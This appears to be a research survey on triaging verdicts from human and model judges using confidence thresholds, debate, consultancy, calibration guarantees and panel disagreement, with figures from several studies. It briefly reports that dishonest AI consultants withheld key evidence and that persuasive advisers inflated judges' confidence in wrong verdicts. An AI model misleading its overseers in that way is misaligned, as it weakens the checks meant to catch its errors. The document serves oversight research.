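Expert review misses errors when the judge is confident in a wrong verdict, because the system accepts any verdict above its confidence threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong about 40 claims, with 60% confidence in each verdict. With a threshold of 75%, the system flags all 40. If a persuasive adviser then raises the judge's confidence to 80% without changing any verdicts, the system accepts all 40 errors. Something like this happened to mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session. Their confidence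 rose by 20.0% with consultancy and by 9.9% with debate.

Confidence can still be useful for triage when the Brier score is high. If a judge overstates its confidence by the same amount on every verdict, the doubtful verdicts still have the lowest confidence, and a team can correct for the overstatement by setting the threshold from past cases with known answers. This correction fails only when the judge's confidence is about as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones. A team can't tell from the Brier score alone which of these problems a judge has.

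Debate did not remove judges' overconfidence in their most confident verdicts, where triage would be most exposed to it. Rahman and colleagues found the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy above 80% confidence. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern above 90% in their debates about science-fiction stories, although judges were better calibrated overall after debate than after consultancy. Averaged across ten-point bands of confidence, the gap was 0.11 after debates between people and 0.17 after consultancy with a person. The lack of an opponent in consultancy may explain some of this difference, since in 52% of the mistaken consultancies the judge never got key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

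A team of judges also needs a threshold that suits all of them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports an experiment with 21 human judges in which Brier scores varied less from judge to judge with debate than with consultancy. With debate, a single threshold is therefore less likely to flag much of one judge's work while letting another's errors through.

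The COVID-19 study's comparison is not entirely fair to consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two sets of sessions began with similar accuracy and Brier scores, but more careful judges might still learn more from any discussion.

Human judges also took about 11 minutes per session, so they would spend about 183 hours judging 1,000 claims before an expert saw any of them. That makes sense only if their time is much cheaper than the expert's.

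### What a confidence threshold would catch

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested confidence as a filter in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted at NeurIPS. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then judged such flights unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

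The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. In the simplest, 92 people each judged one debate alone, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterward. It started below 50% because about half of the participants held a false belief about the general topic, for example that no one had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In a separate group of 80, consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

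To test the filter, Carro and colleagues pooled the single-judge debates with verdicts that other participants gave after a debate but before discussing it in a group. Accuracy was 61.3% over the whole pool, 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with at least 85. The strictest filter kept 27.6% of the verdicts. For every 1,000 verdicts, sending an expert everything below 85 would give these results:

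| | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an expert | 724 | 318 | 44% |
| Accepted | 276 | 69 | 25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 387 | 39% |

Flag recall is 82%, only 10 points above the escalation rate of 72%. An expert who reviewed 724 verdicts at random would find about 280 errors, only 38 fewer than with the flag. The flag saves a little over a quarter of the expert's time. A quarter of the verdicts it accepts are wrong, although a stated confidence of 85 or more implies an error rate of at most 15%. A threshold of 75 would be better here because it accepts more verdicts at almost the same accuracy.

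These percentages are consistent with a pool of about 217 verdicts, with 60 above the threshold and 15 of those wrong. With so few cases, the true error rate among accepted verdicts could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%. Confidence seems to contain some information, but it is a weak flag.

A judge's confidence can also mislead when judges start with different beliefs. In the single-judge debates, participants who began with a true general belief were right 70.2% of the time afterwards, with an average confidence of 66. Those who began with a false belief were right only 44.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 70. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to pass the less accurate group's verdicts more often.

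For these questions, asking a model would have worked better. GPT-5.2 answered 84.85% of them correctly before reading any debate, so accepting all of its answers would have left an error rate of 15%, compared with 25% for people's most confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues point out that the facts were probably in the model's training data. Human judges become useful for triage when models can't answer correctly, or when the operator can't trust them to answer honestly.

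### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. Each judged nearly 200 transcripts, with every debate appearing in two orders.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 89.5 | 89.8 |
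| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 96.1 | 96.9 |

Only GPT-5.2's change in accuracy was statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's drop came close (p = 0.068). Average confidence barely changed for any of the models. Claude's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly before the debate but was nearly six points too high afterwards, so a confidence threshold tuned on its answers before the debate would let through more errors than expected.

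The small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, while its confidence stayed above 93 in every version of the experiment. Much of the problem came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second, so at least 41% of the questions must have received different verdicts in the two orders. For a judge like this, running each debate in both orders and flagging conflicting verdicts would be far more informative than its stated confidence.

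A false belief can even make a model more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. In other runs, Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. They measured how often a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% means that confidence is uninformative. This happened 83% to 89% of the time for judges with true beliefs and 10% to 37% of the time for judges with false ones. With the second group, a confidence threshold would mostly send experts the correct verdicts and accept the wrong ones. The beliefs were artificial, but a model with a real misconception could have the same problem.

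However, telling a judge to adopt an identity sometimes helps. On the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues' GPT-4o judge was right 69.8% of the time after debate. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it took on the background and beliefs of a human participant and the debaters knew that background.

### Verdicts that change during the debate

Both studies recorded verdicts before and after the debate, so a change in the judge's verdict is another possible flag. It requires one extra answer per item and doesn't depend on how the judge uses a confidence scale. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

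| Judge | Verdicts | Changed | Wrong among changed | Wrong among unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, science claims | 92 | 23 | 4 (17%) | 35 (51%) |
| People, COVID-19 claims | 448 | 117 | 43 (37%) | 91 (27%) |
| GPT-5.2, science claims | 198 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 17 (9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science claims | 190 | 22 | 17 (77%) | 23 (14%) |

Sending Claude's changed verdicts to an expert would catch 17 of its 40 errors while escalating only 12% of the items. But Claude had answered those 17 items correctly before the debate led it to change its verdicts. Without the debate, there would have been 28 errors. Debating and then reviewing the 22 changed verdicts leaves 23, which is five fewer. Reviewing 22 of the first answers at random would remove about three.

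When people judged the science claims, the same rule would have been worse than chance. Most of them started with the wrong answer, so changing their minds usually meant correcting it, and the unchanged verdicts were the ones that needed an expert. On the COVID-19 claims, where most judges started with the right answer, changed verdicts were somewhat more likely to be wrong. A team would have to know how accurate its judges were at the start before deciding whether to review the changed or the unchanged verdicts.

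### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

Results for model judges are mixed, so it is unclear when a debate is worth running. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this on 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer the rule that transforms a grid of colours. A strong model proposed an answer, and another copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. This baseline is a fairer form of consultancy because the model is not made to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

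The researchers scored judges on macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one kind of answer, and macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
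|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This is the most useful kind of improvement, because triage would otherwise accept those errors. Elasky and colleagues attribute it to two conditions: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed in the other two pairs. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established.

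*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case where a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes can't have a total below 2*n* − 1, which the program failed to check. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of three, saw that the minimum was five, and rejected the program.

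A better judge can replace most of this help. When Elasky and colleagues swapped the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge for the 122-billion-parameter version, debate's advantage on the code problems fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions cut the advantage to 7.3 points. In both cases the judge scored higher without a critic, while its scores with debate barely changed. A team should therefore try a stronger judge and a simpler prompt before adding debate.

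If debate still helps, one message from the critic is probably enough. In the successful pairs, verdicts based only on the critic's opening statement matched verdicts based on the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

When the critic can choose whether to object, its objections can also serve as a flag, which they can't when it is assigned to object every time. In one gpt-oss case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge's table of checks included that input but relied on a special rule that wasn't in the code, and the judge rejected the objection with high confidence. A confidence threshold would have accepted this error, but it would have been flagged if every item on which the judge overrules the critic went to an expert. Elasky and colleagues did not test such a rule.

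They recommend that a team audit debate before relying on it for a new kind of task. The team labels a small sample, checks whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and reads some transcripts to see whether the judge verifies objections. For triage, the team can use the same sample to count how many wrong verdicts fall above the proposed confidence threshold and how many of those the critic objected to.

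## Panels of model judges and thresholds with a guarantee

A team that tests a confidence threshold on a small labelled sample might find that 6% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. The error rate on new items could be higher, because the sample may have had fewer errors by chance. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, shows how to choose a threshold that accounts for this possibility. Its judges are language models that read two answers to a request and predict which one most people would prefer. A judge that isn't confident enough gives no verdict, and a triage system would send that item to a person.

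### Finding the lowest safe threshold

The team first decides how much disagreement with people it will tolerate among accepted verdicts, say 10%. The procedure then has five steps:

1. People label a random sample of items, called the calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 items in their main tests.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
3. Starting from a high threshold, the team counts the items that pass it and the verdicts among them that disagree with the human label.
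4. From these counts, the team calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the team lowers the threshold and repeats steps 3 and 4. The system uses the last threshold that passed before the first failure.

The upper bound is the highest true rate that could still plausibly have produced so few disagreements. If *n* items pass the threshold and *k* of them disagree, it is

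$$R^{+} = \max\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

where Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements among *n* random items when the true rate is *R*. Setting δ to 10% gives a 90% upper bound.

Suppose 300 calibration items pass a threshold of 0.90, and 18 of them (6%) disagree with the human label. If the true disagreement rate were 8.2%, a sample would contain 18 or fewer disagreements only 10% of the time. The upper bound on the true rate is therefore 8.2%, which is within the 10% limit on disagreement. At a threshold of 0.85, 340 items pass and 28 (8.2%) disagree, which gives a bound of 10.5%. This is over the limit, so the search stops and the system keeps the threshold of 0.90.

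Strict limits require many labels. Even if no verdicts disagree, it takes 22 labeled items to bring the bound below 10% and 230 to bring it below 1%. The search therefore has to start at a threshold that enough items pass.

The bound is valid for any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few items to accept. To get a better score, Jung and colleagues gave the judge five prompts, each with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They call the five copies simulated annotators. When the copies disagree, the average moves toward 50%. On a set of chatbot answers, the method cut the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Imitating real people seems to explain little of the gain, because the gap was still only 0.113 when the example preferences were random.

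In a test on summaries of forum posts, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people, and they repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. A cheap judge, Mistral-7B, went first and passed doubtful items to GPT-3.5-turbo, which passed its own doubtful items to GPT-4-turbo. All three models are now old.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
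| GPT-4-turbo, accept confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method tunes a threshold on past cases without allowing for luck, and it missed the target more than half of the time. Using the upper bound made the result reliable and lowered coverage by only two percentage points, although the two methods also used different judges. People would still have to review 44% of the items.

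### SCOPE, a looser limit with a better score

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, presented at the ICML conference, changed both the confidence score and the rule for setting the threshold. Their score corrects for a judge's habit of favouring whichever answer comes first or second. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities that answer A is better:

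$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{A first}} + p_{\text{A second}})$$

If the judge gives A a 95% chance when A comes first and a 15% chance when it comes second, the average is 55%. SCOPE's uncertainty score is the entropy of this average, which is highest at 50%, so SCOPE treats the verdict as very uncertain.

Badshah and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one. Across four open models and three benchmarks, this happened 69% to 82% of the time with the two-order score. With the confidence that judges stated in words, it happened 45% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. The two-order score also did better than checking whether the two verdicts matched. It needs the model's internal probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

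SCOPE accepts a threshold if the number of disagreements above it, plus one, is at most the limit times the number of items that pass. With 300 passing items and a 10% limit, it allows up to 29 disagreements, while Jung and colleagues' rule allows 22. Jung and colleagues' limit holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. SCOPE's limit holds on average across calibration sets, so an individual set can produce a threshold that lets through more errors than the limit allows.

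In 1,000 random splits with a 10% limit, SCOPE's average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Because the average was so close to the limit, many individual splits probably exceeded it. A team normally calibrates only once, so the stricter rule is the better choice if exceeding the limit would do real damage.

SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold tuned without a correction for luck. But that baseline used a different confidence score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new rule.

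### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees limit the share of accepted items that are wrong, which is the unflagged error rate. They don't determine what share of all errors the flag catches. SCOPE's published averages give approximate figures for both. All three rows use a 10% limit, and the counts are per 1,000 items.

| Judge and benchmark | Wrong verdicts in total | Items escalated | Wrong verdicts escalated | Flag recall | Unflagged error rate |
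|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 262 | 754 | 238 | 91% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 233 | 457 | 180 | 77% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 106 | 17 | 10 | 9% | 9.8% |

The last judge was wrong on only 10.6% of items, so catching ten errors was enough to meet the limit, and the other 96 errors got through. A team with a judge this good should set a stricter limit, but that can sharply reduce the share of verdicts accepted. On MT-Bench, tightening the limit from 10% to 5% cut the share that Llama could accept from 54% to 7%.

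*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses a similar procedure to limit errors in the whole dataset, including the items that experts label. If a system accepts half of the items and 10% of those are wrong, then 5% of the whole dataset is wrong, assuming the experts make no mistakes. This kind of limit suits a team that publishes human and model labels together, as Ban and colleagues did with their search benchmark.

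A system can also meet an overall error limit while doing badly on one type of item. Suppose it accepts 900 answers to general questions, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 answers to legal questions, of which 40% are wrong. The overall error rate is 8.5%, within a 10% limit. A team that cares about the legal questions needs a separate calibration set for them.

The guarantee's most serious omission is change over time, because it assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tried a mild change by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. 91% of runs still met the 85% agreement target, while coverage fell from about 63% to 55%. But the questions all came from the same website, and the judges stayed the same.

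*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how calibration can fail even when the prompts are identical. If a new version of the model under review writes longer answers and the judge is biased towards longer answers, the same confidence score goes with a different chance of being right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proves that comparing the judge's overall accuracy on old and new data can't establish whether the calibration still holds.

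A random audit can test whether the 10% error limit still holds. Suppose an expert checks 100 randomly chosen accepted items each month. If five are wrong, the 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 9%, which is within the limit. If six are wrong, the bound rises above 10%, and the team should recalibrate.

### Vote margins in A/B tests

The score can also come from a panel, as the margin by which one verdict beats the other. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tried this on A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and records which does better. Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots from 330 real tests and predicted the winner of each. It voted 16 to 20 times per test, with the order of the screenshots varied, so the panel was really one model answering many times. The margin is

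$$\text{margin} = \frac{|\text{votes for A} - \text{votes for B}|}{\text{all votes}}$$

With 20 votes, a split of 16 to 4 gives a margin of 0.6.

Accuracy is misleading here because the new version of the page had won about three-quarters of the tests, so a judge could score well by always choosing it. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

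Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match the real winner, and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match if the judge kept its total number of verdicts for each side but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Verdicts kept | Coverage | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, statistically significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 |
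| Margin of at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 |
| Margin of at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 |

Keeping only the clear majorities roughly doubled kappa, from 0.141 to 0.294, but agreement was still weak. The 95% intervals overlap (0.034 to 0.248 for all verdicts, 0.112 to 0.470 for clear majorities). Dooskin also chose the threshold after comparing several. The last column is a useful check because 44% of the recorded winners came from tests in which the difference between the pages could have been due to chance.

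The panel did poorly in a follow-up on 109 other tests. It was unanimous on 33 of them and right on 25 of those, or 76%, while always choosing the new page would have been right on 31. The panel chose the old page six times, wrongly each time, and missed both tests that the old page had won, so kappa was −0.100. Thirty-three verdicts are too few to be conclusive. But an earlier run had also been unanimous on 31 of the 33 tests and had reached the same verdict on all 31, so the judge's consistency is little evidence of its accuracy. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from this judge are worth about two independent ones.

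Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of prediction, which is a reason for caution, although the paper reports its failed checks in detail.

Sending the unclear cases to an expert would not have helped either. Fifteen practitioners did no better than chance at predicting the winners of 50 A/B tests (κ = −0.03), so the only useful way to escalate a case in this task is to run the test.

### Spread among judges in a wargame

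Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, found no useful signal in disagreement among a panel of model judges. The study used 378 actions from nine games of a crisis exercise about AI agents breaking into a company's servers. A player proposes an action, an adjudicator decides how hard it is, and a 20-sided die roll determines whether it succeeds. Four models from different developers, including Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judged the difficulty, and the panel used the median of their judgments.

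Epstein kept the original die rolls and compared the panel's outcomes with those from a fixed rulebook. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes. Epstein had predicted more changes when the judges' ratings were far apart, but the panel changed 9.1% of outcomes with the narrowest spreads, 10.9% with medium spreads and 10.5% with the widest. The correlation between spread and a changed outcome was 0.02.

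The system also recorded a judge as abstaining if its confidence was below 0.4. This never happened in 1,511 rulings, where the lowest confidence was 0.56. The threshold was too low for judges that rarely report low confidence. Jung and colleagues' search would have set it within the range of scores the judges used, but that search needs correct labels, which a wargame doesn't have.

The two studies probably differ mainly because Dooskin compared verdicts with real winners, while Epstein had no correct answers to check against and used a rulebook that could itself be wrong. A wide spread might have marked the hard cases without predicting where the panel would disagree with the rulebook.

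The die roll also hides much of any signal, because most differences between the panel and the rulebook don't change the outcome, whatever the spread. If the rulebook requires a roll of 10 and the panel requires 8, for example, the outcome changes only on a roll of 8 or 9, which happens one time in ten.

A vote margin shows how close the panel is to changing its verdict, whereas Epstein's spread is the gap between the most and least generous judges' scores. One extreme judge can therefore widen the spread while barely moving the median.

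Random variation in each judge's rulings is another likely cause. When judges set the difficulty freely, as the panel members did, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes. Running the same judge again changed 15.9% for Opus and 13.5% for Gemini, so most of the disagreement between the two would have appeared between two runs of one model. When the judges could only adjust the rulebook's difficulty, a second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus and 6.1% for Gemini. A team that wants disagreement between judges to be informative should therefore give them a tight rubric and check how often each one changes its ruling when run again.

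Panels look more promising for questions with checkable answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on reasoning problems, the level of agreement among three or four models from different families is a calibrated signal for when to abstain, except where the models share a misconception.

### Setting a threshold after a debate

The same search can set a threshold for debate verdicts. The team runs the full debate on every calibration item, records a confidence score after the last round and looks for the lowest safe threshold. It then has to keep the models, prompts and number of rounds fixed, because changing any of them could change what the score means.

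The final vote alone is a poor score. Shu's code judges were wrong about 22 of the 289 programs on which their final vote was unanimous, so the 90% upper bound on the error rate for unanimous votes is about 10%. No threshold on the vote can separate those errors from the correct unanimous decisions, so a team with a 5% limit on the error rate would have to send every program to an expert.

Even when models vote the same way, their probabilities can differ. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, with each model stating a probability for every option. The system averages the probabilities and keeps every option above a cutoff learned from past questions. If one option remains, the system accepts it. If several remain, a person gets the shortlist, and if none remain, a person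 reviews the whole question.

Across 4,158 test questions from eight subjects, the debates reached a unanimous wrong answer on 586 and a unanimous right answer on 3,434. The table shows how many of these unanimous cases still had more than one option on the shortlist.

| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
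| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Across all subjects, the flag would reduce the error rate among accepted unanimous answers from 14.6% to about 4.3%. Experts would review 39% of the unanimous answers, and about 30% of those they reviewed would be wrong. The debaters' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information that was missing from their votes. In law, though, the flag would send nearly every answer to an expert, and in mathematics it would miss most of the errors.

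The guarantee is that the correct answer is on the shortlist at least 95% of the time, averaged over all questions. It does not limit the error rate among the answers the system accepts. It also applies only when the number of rounds is fixed in advance, because if the system stops as soon as one option remains, each round gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer.

A simple rule did about as well as the more elaborate method. Flagging every answer with an average probability below 95% caught 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate method caught about 15 more errors but required 190 more reviews, or about 13 for each additional error.

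Wang and colleagues also calculated shortlists before the models had seen each other's answers. With the same 95% target, debate shortened the average shortlist in seven of the eight subjects. In physics it fell from 2.09 options to 1.27, while in health, the one exception, it grew from 3.73 to 4.13.

In a second paper, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried a limit on accepted errors. Their system compares each debate with past debates that had similar probabilities. It accepts the answer if a cautious estimate of accuracy in those past debates is high enough, and otherwise continues the debate or calls a person. On a broad set of professional and academic questions, it accepted 71.1% of answers, and 93.9% of those were right. When a plain confidence threshold was tuned to accept the same share, 93.8% of the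 accepted answers were right.

The guarantee in that test was too loose to be useful. The team allowed the system to accept wrong answers on up to 38% of all questions, although accepting every final answer would have produced errors on only about 16%. This limit was higher than the debate's error rate on each of the six benchmarks. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how accuracy varies between similar debates, which the researchers could check only indirectly.

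Neither paper applies Jung and colleagues' exact procedure to a debate, and doing so would not always be worthwhile. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports debates about whether sources support a claim. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time, while those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time. With a 10% error limit, the search would almost certainly fail at its first threshold and send every item to an expert, which would keep errors within the limit but save no expert time.

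A guarantee can also cover a system that, like *TRAE*, uses its second stage only for uncertain items. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system whose second stage uses retrieval instead of debate. The judge re-evaluates uncertain items with retrieved information, and the system abstains if the judge is still unsure. The guarantee covers both thresholds together, and the system accepts more items than it would if it abstained immediately. A team could test whether debate is useful as the second stage by calibrating the system with and without it, using the same error limit and labelled items. If debate raised coverage from 50% to 60%, experts would have 100 fewer items to review per 1,000.

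## Content moderation and other items on which experts disagree

Jung and colleagues' guarantee limits how often accepted verdicts differ from a human label, which is useful only if another person would have given the same label. Moderators often disagree about whether a post is hateful, and doctors often disagree about whether a chatbot's advice is good enough. If one expert labels such an item, the next might choose the opposite label. A triage system therefore needs to determine whether an expert can settle a flagged item.

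A judge can be at 50–50 for two reasons, which Lail separates by the effect of one more expert label:

- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the judge's ignorance of how experts would answer. Expert labels reduce it.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is real disagreement among the experts. More labels measure the disagreement more precisely but don't reduce it.

### Five moderators with different priorities

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for contested posts by comparing models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities: preventing harm, reading the context, enforcing community norms, protecting free expression and applying the law. Each copy read a post, wrote a justification and voted to keep or remove the post. The copies never saw one another's answers, so this was not a debate, but a debate system could run the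 same analysis on its first votes.

The verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match. The justifications count as similar if their average cosine similarity, a measure of how close texts are in meaning, is at least 0.72. The test used 1,000 posts from a hate-speech collection that keeps every annotator's rating. Human disagreement is the spread of those ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the default actions that Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, a companion paper.

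| Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 | Accept, and keep the various reasons |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 | Accept |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 | Look for more context |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 | Send to a person |

Copies of the model that give different justifications may have understood the post differently, so more context could help. Copies that describe a post the same way but vote differently are probably weighing values differently. Any post that is high risk or subject to a legal requirement goes to a person, regardless of the defaults.

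Using the four patterns to find highly disputed posts gave an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the split in the votes and 0.51 for the similarity of the justifications alone. This improvement depended on giving the prompts different priorities, since the score fell to 0.50 with five identical prompts.

Wawer and Chudziak give no escalation rate, but their counts imply two possible ones. Escalating only the posts in the last row would give a rate of 12.7%, and escalating every post with conflicting verdicts would give 76.2%. The F1 score of 0.59 fits neither very well. A post is highly disputed if it falls in the top quarter for human disagreement. If that means 250 of the 1,000 posts, escalating 762 could score at most 0.49. Escalating 127 would score 0.59 only if about 111 of them were highly disputed, which seems too many when their average disagreement is only slightly above that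 of the other 635 posts with conflicting verdicts.

The companion paper gives clearer figures for an earlier test on 600 posts. The flag sent about 420 posts (70%) to people, and 40.1% of these were highly disputed. It caught 169 of the 200 highly disputed posts (84.5%), while a random 420 would have included 140. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, the workshop version of that test, found no statistically significant gap in human disagreement between the two groups with conflicting verdicts.

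The studies didn't score any verdict as right or wrong, so these figures don't measure error and can't show how many bad decisions the system would accept.

One test post complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are "destroying everything we built". The copies focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and the other three voted to keep it. The copies' justifications had a similarity of 0.78, so the post counts as a conflict of values. But the harm-focused copy read it as dehumanising a group, while the context-focused copy read it as a political grievance. They disagreed about what the post meant, and knowing who "these people" were might have settled that disagreement. The similarity score may show only that the justifications discuss the same topics.

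Wawer and Chudziak caution that disagreement between agents differs from differences in human values. Their agents all use one model and share its blind spots, and the justifications they write may be rationalisations. Human annotators can also disagree because of missing context, unclear items or careless labelling. The researchers therefore treat the pattern as a reason to look at a post, without claiming to know why people disagree about it.

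### Measuring ignorance and disagreement separately

Lail starts from a judge that predicts how a whole group of experts would divide, for instance 50% "keep" and 50% "remove". The method treats this prediction as if it were a small number of expert labels, then adds the real ones:

$$\alpha = \lambda \hat q + c$$

Here $\hat q$ is the predicted split, *c* is the count of real labels for each answer, and λ is the number of labels that the prediction is worth. A regression on labels already collected estimates λ for each item. Dividing α by its total gives *m*, the current best estimate of the split. The uncertainty then separates into two parts:

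$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p) \mid c] + I(y; p \mid c)$$

*H* is entropy, which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. *p* is the true split among experts, and *y* is the next expert's label. In words, the total uncertainty about the next label equals the expected disagreement among experts plus the judge's ignorance, which is the amount the next label would reveal about the true split.

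Suppose a judge predicts that moderators will split 50–50 on each of two posts, and each prediction counts as much as two labels. Twenty moderators have already labelled post A, and they split evenly. No moderator has seen post B, which uses slang the judge doesn't know.

| | Post A, contested | Post B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's prediction | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Expert labels so far | 10 keep, 10 remove | None |
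| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected disagreement | 0.97 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Ignorance | 0.03 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Estimated share for "remove" after one more "remove" label | 52% | 67% |

Nobody knows yet whether moderators disagree about post B, so its 0.72 bits is an average over all the splits that are still possible. A system that ranks by total uncertainty would rank the two posts equally. By Lail's formula, the expected reduction in squared error from one more label is about 59 times as large for post B as for post A. If the next five moderators all vote to remove post B, the estimate rises to 86%. Five more votes on post A would mostly confirm that moderators disagree.

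Lail first tested the method on the 500 imaginary dice. Each die stands for a group of experts and each roll for one expert's label, so both the true disagreement and the judge's error are known exactly. Estimated ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement. Estimated disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the error. With more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed close to its true value.

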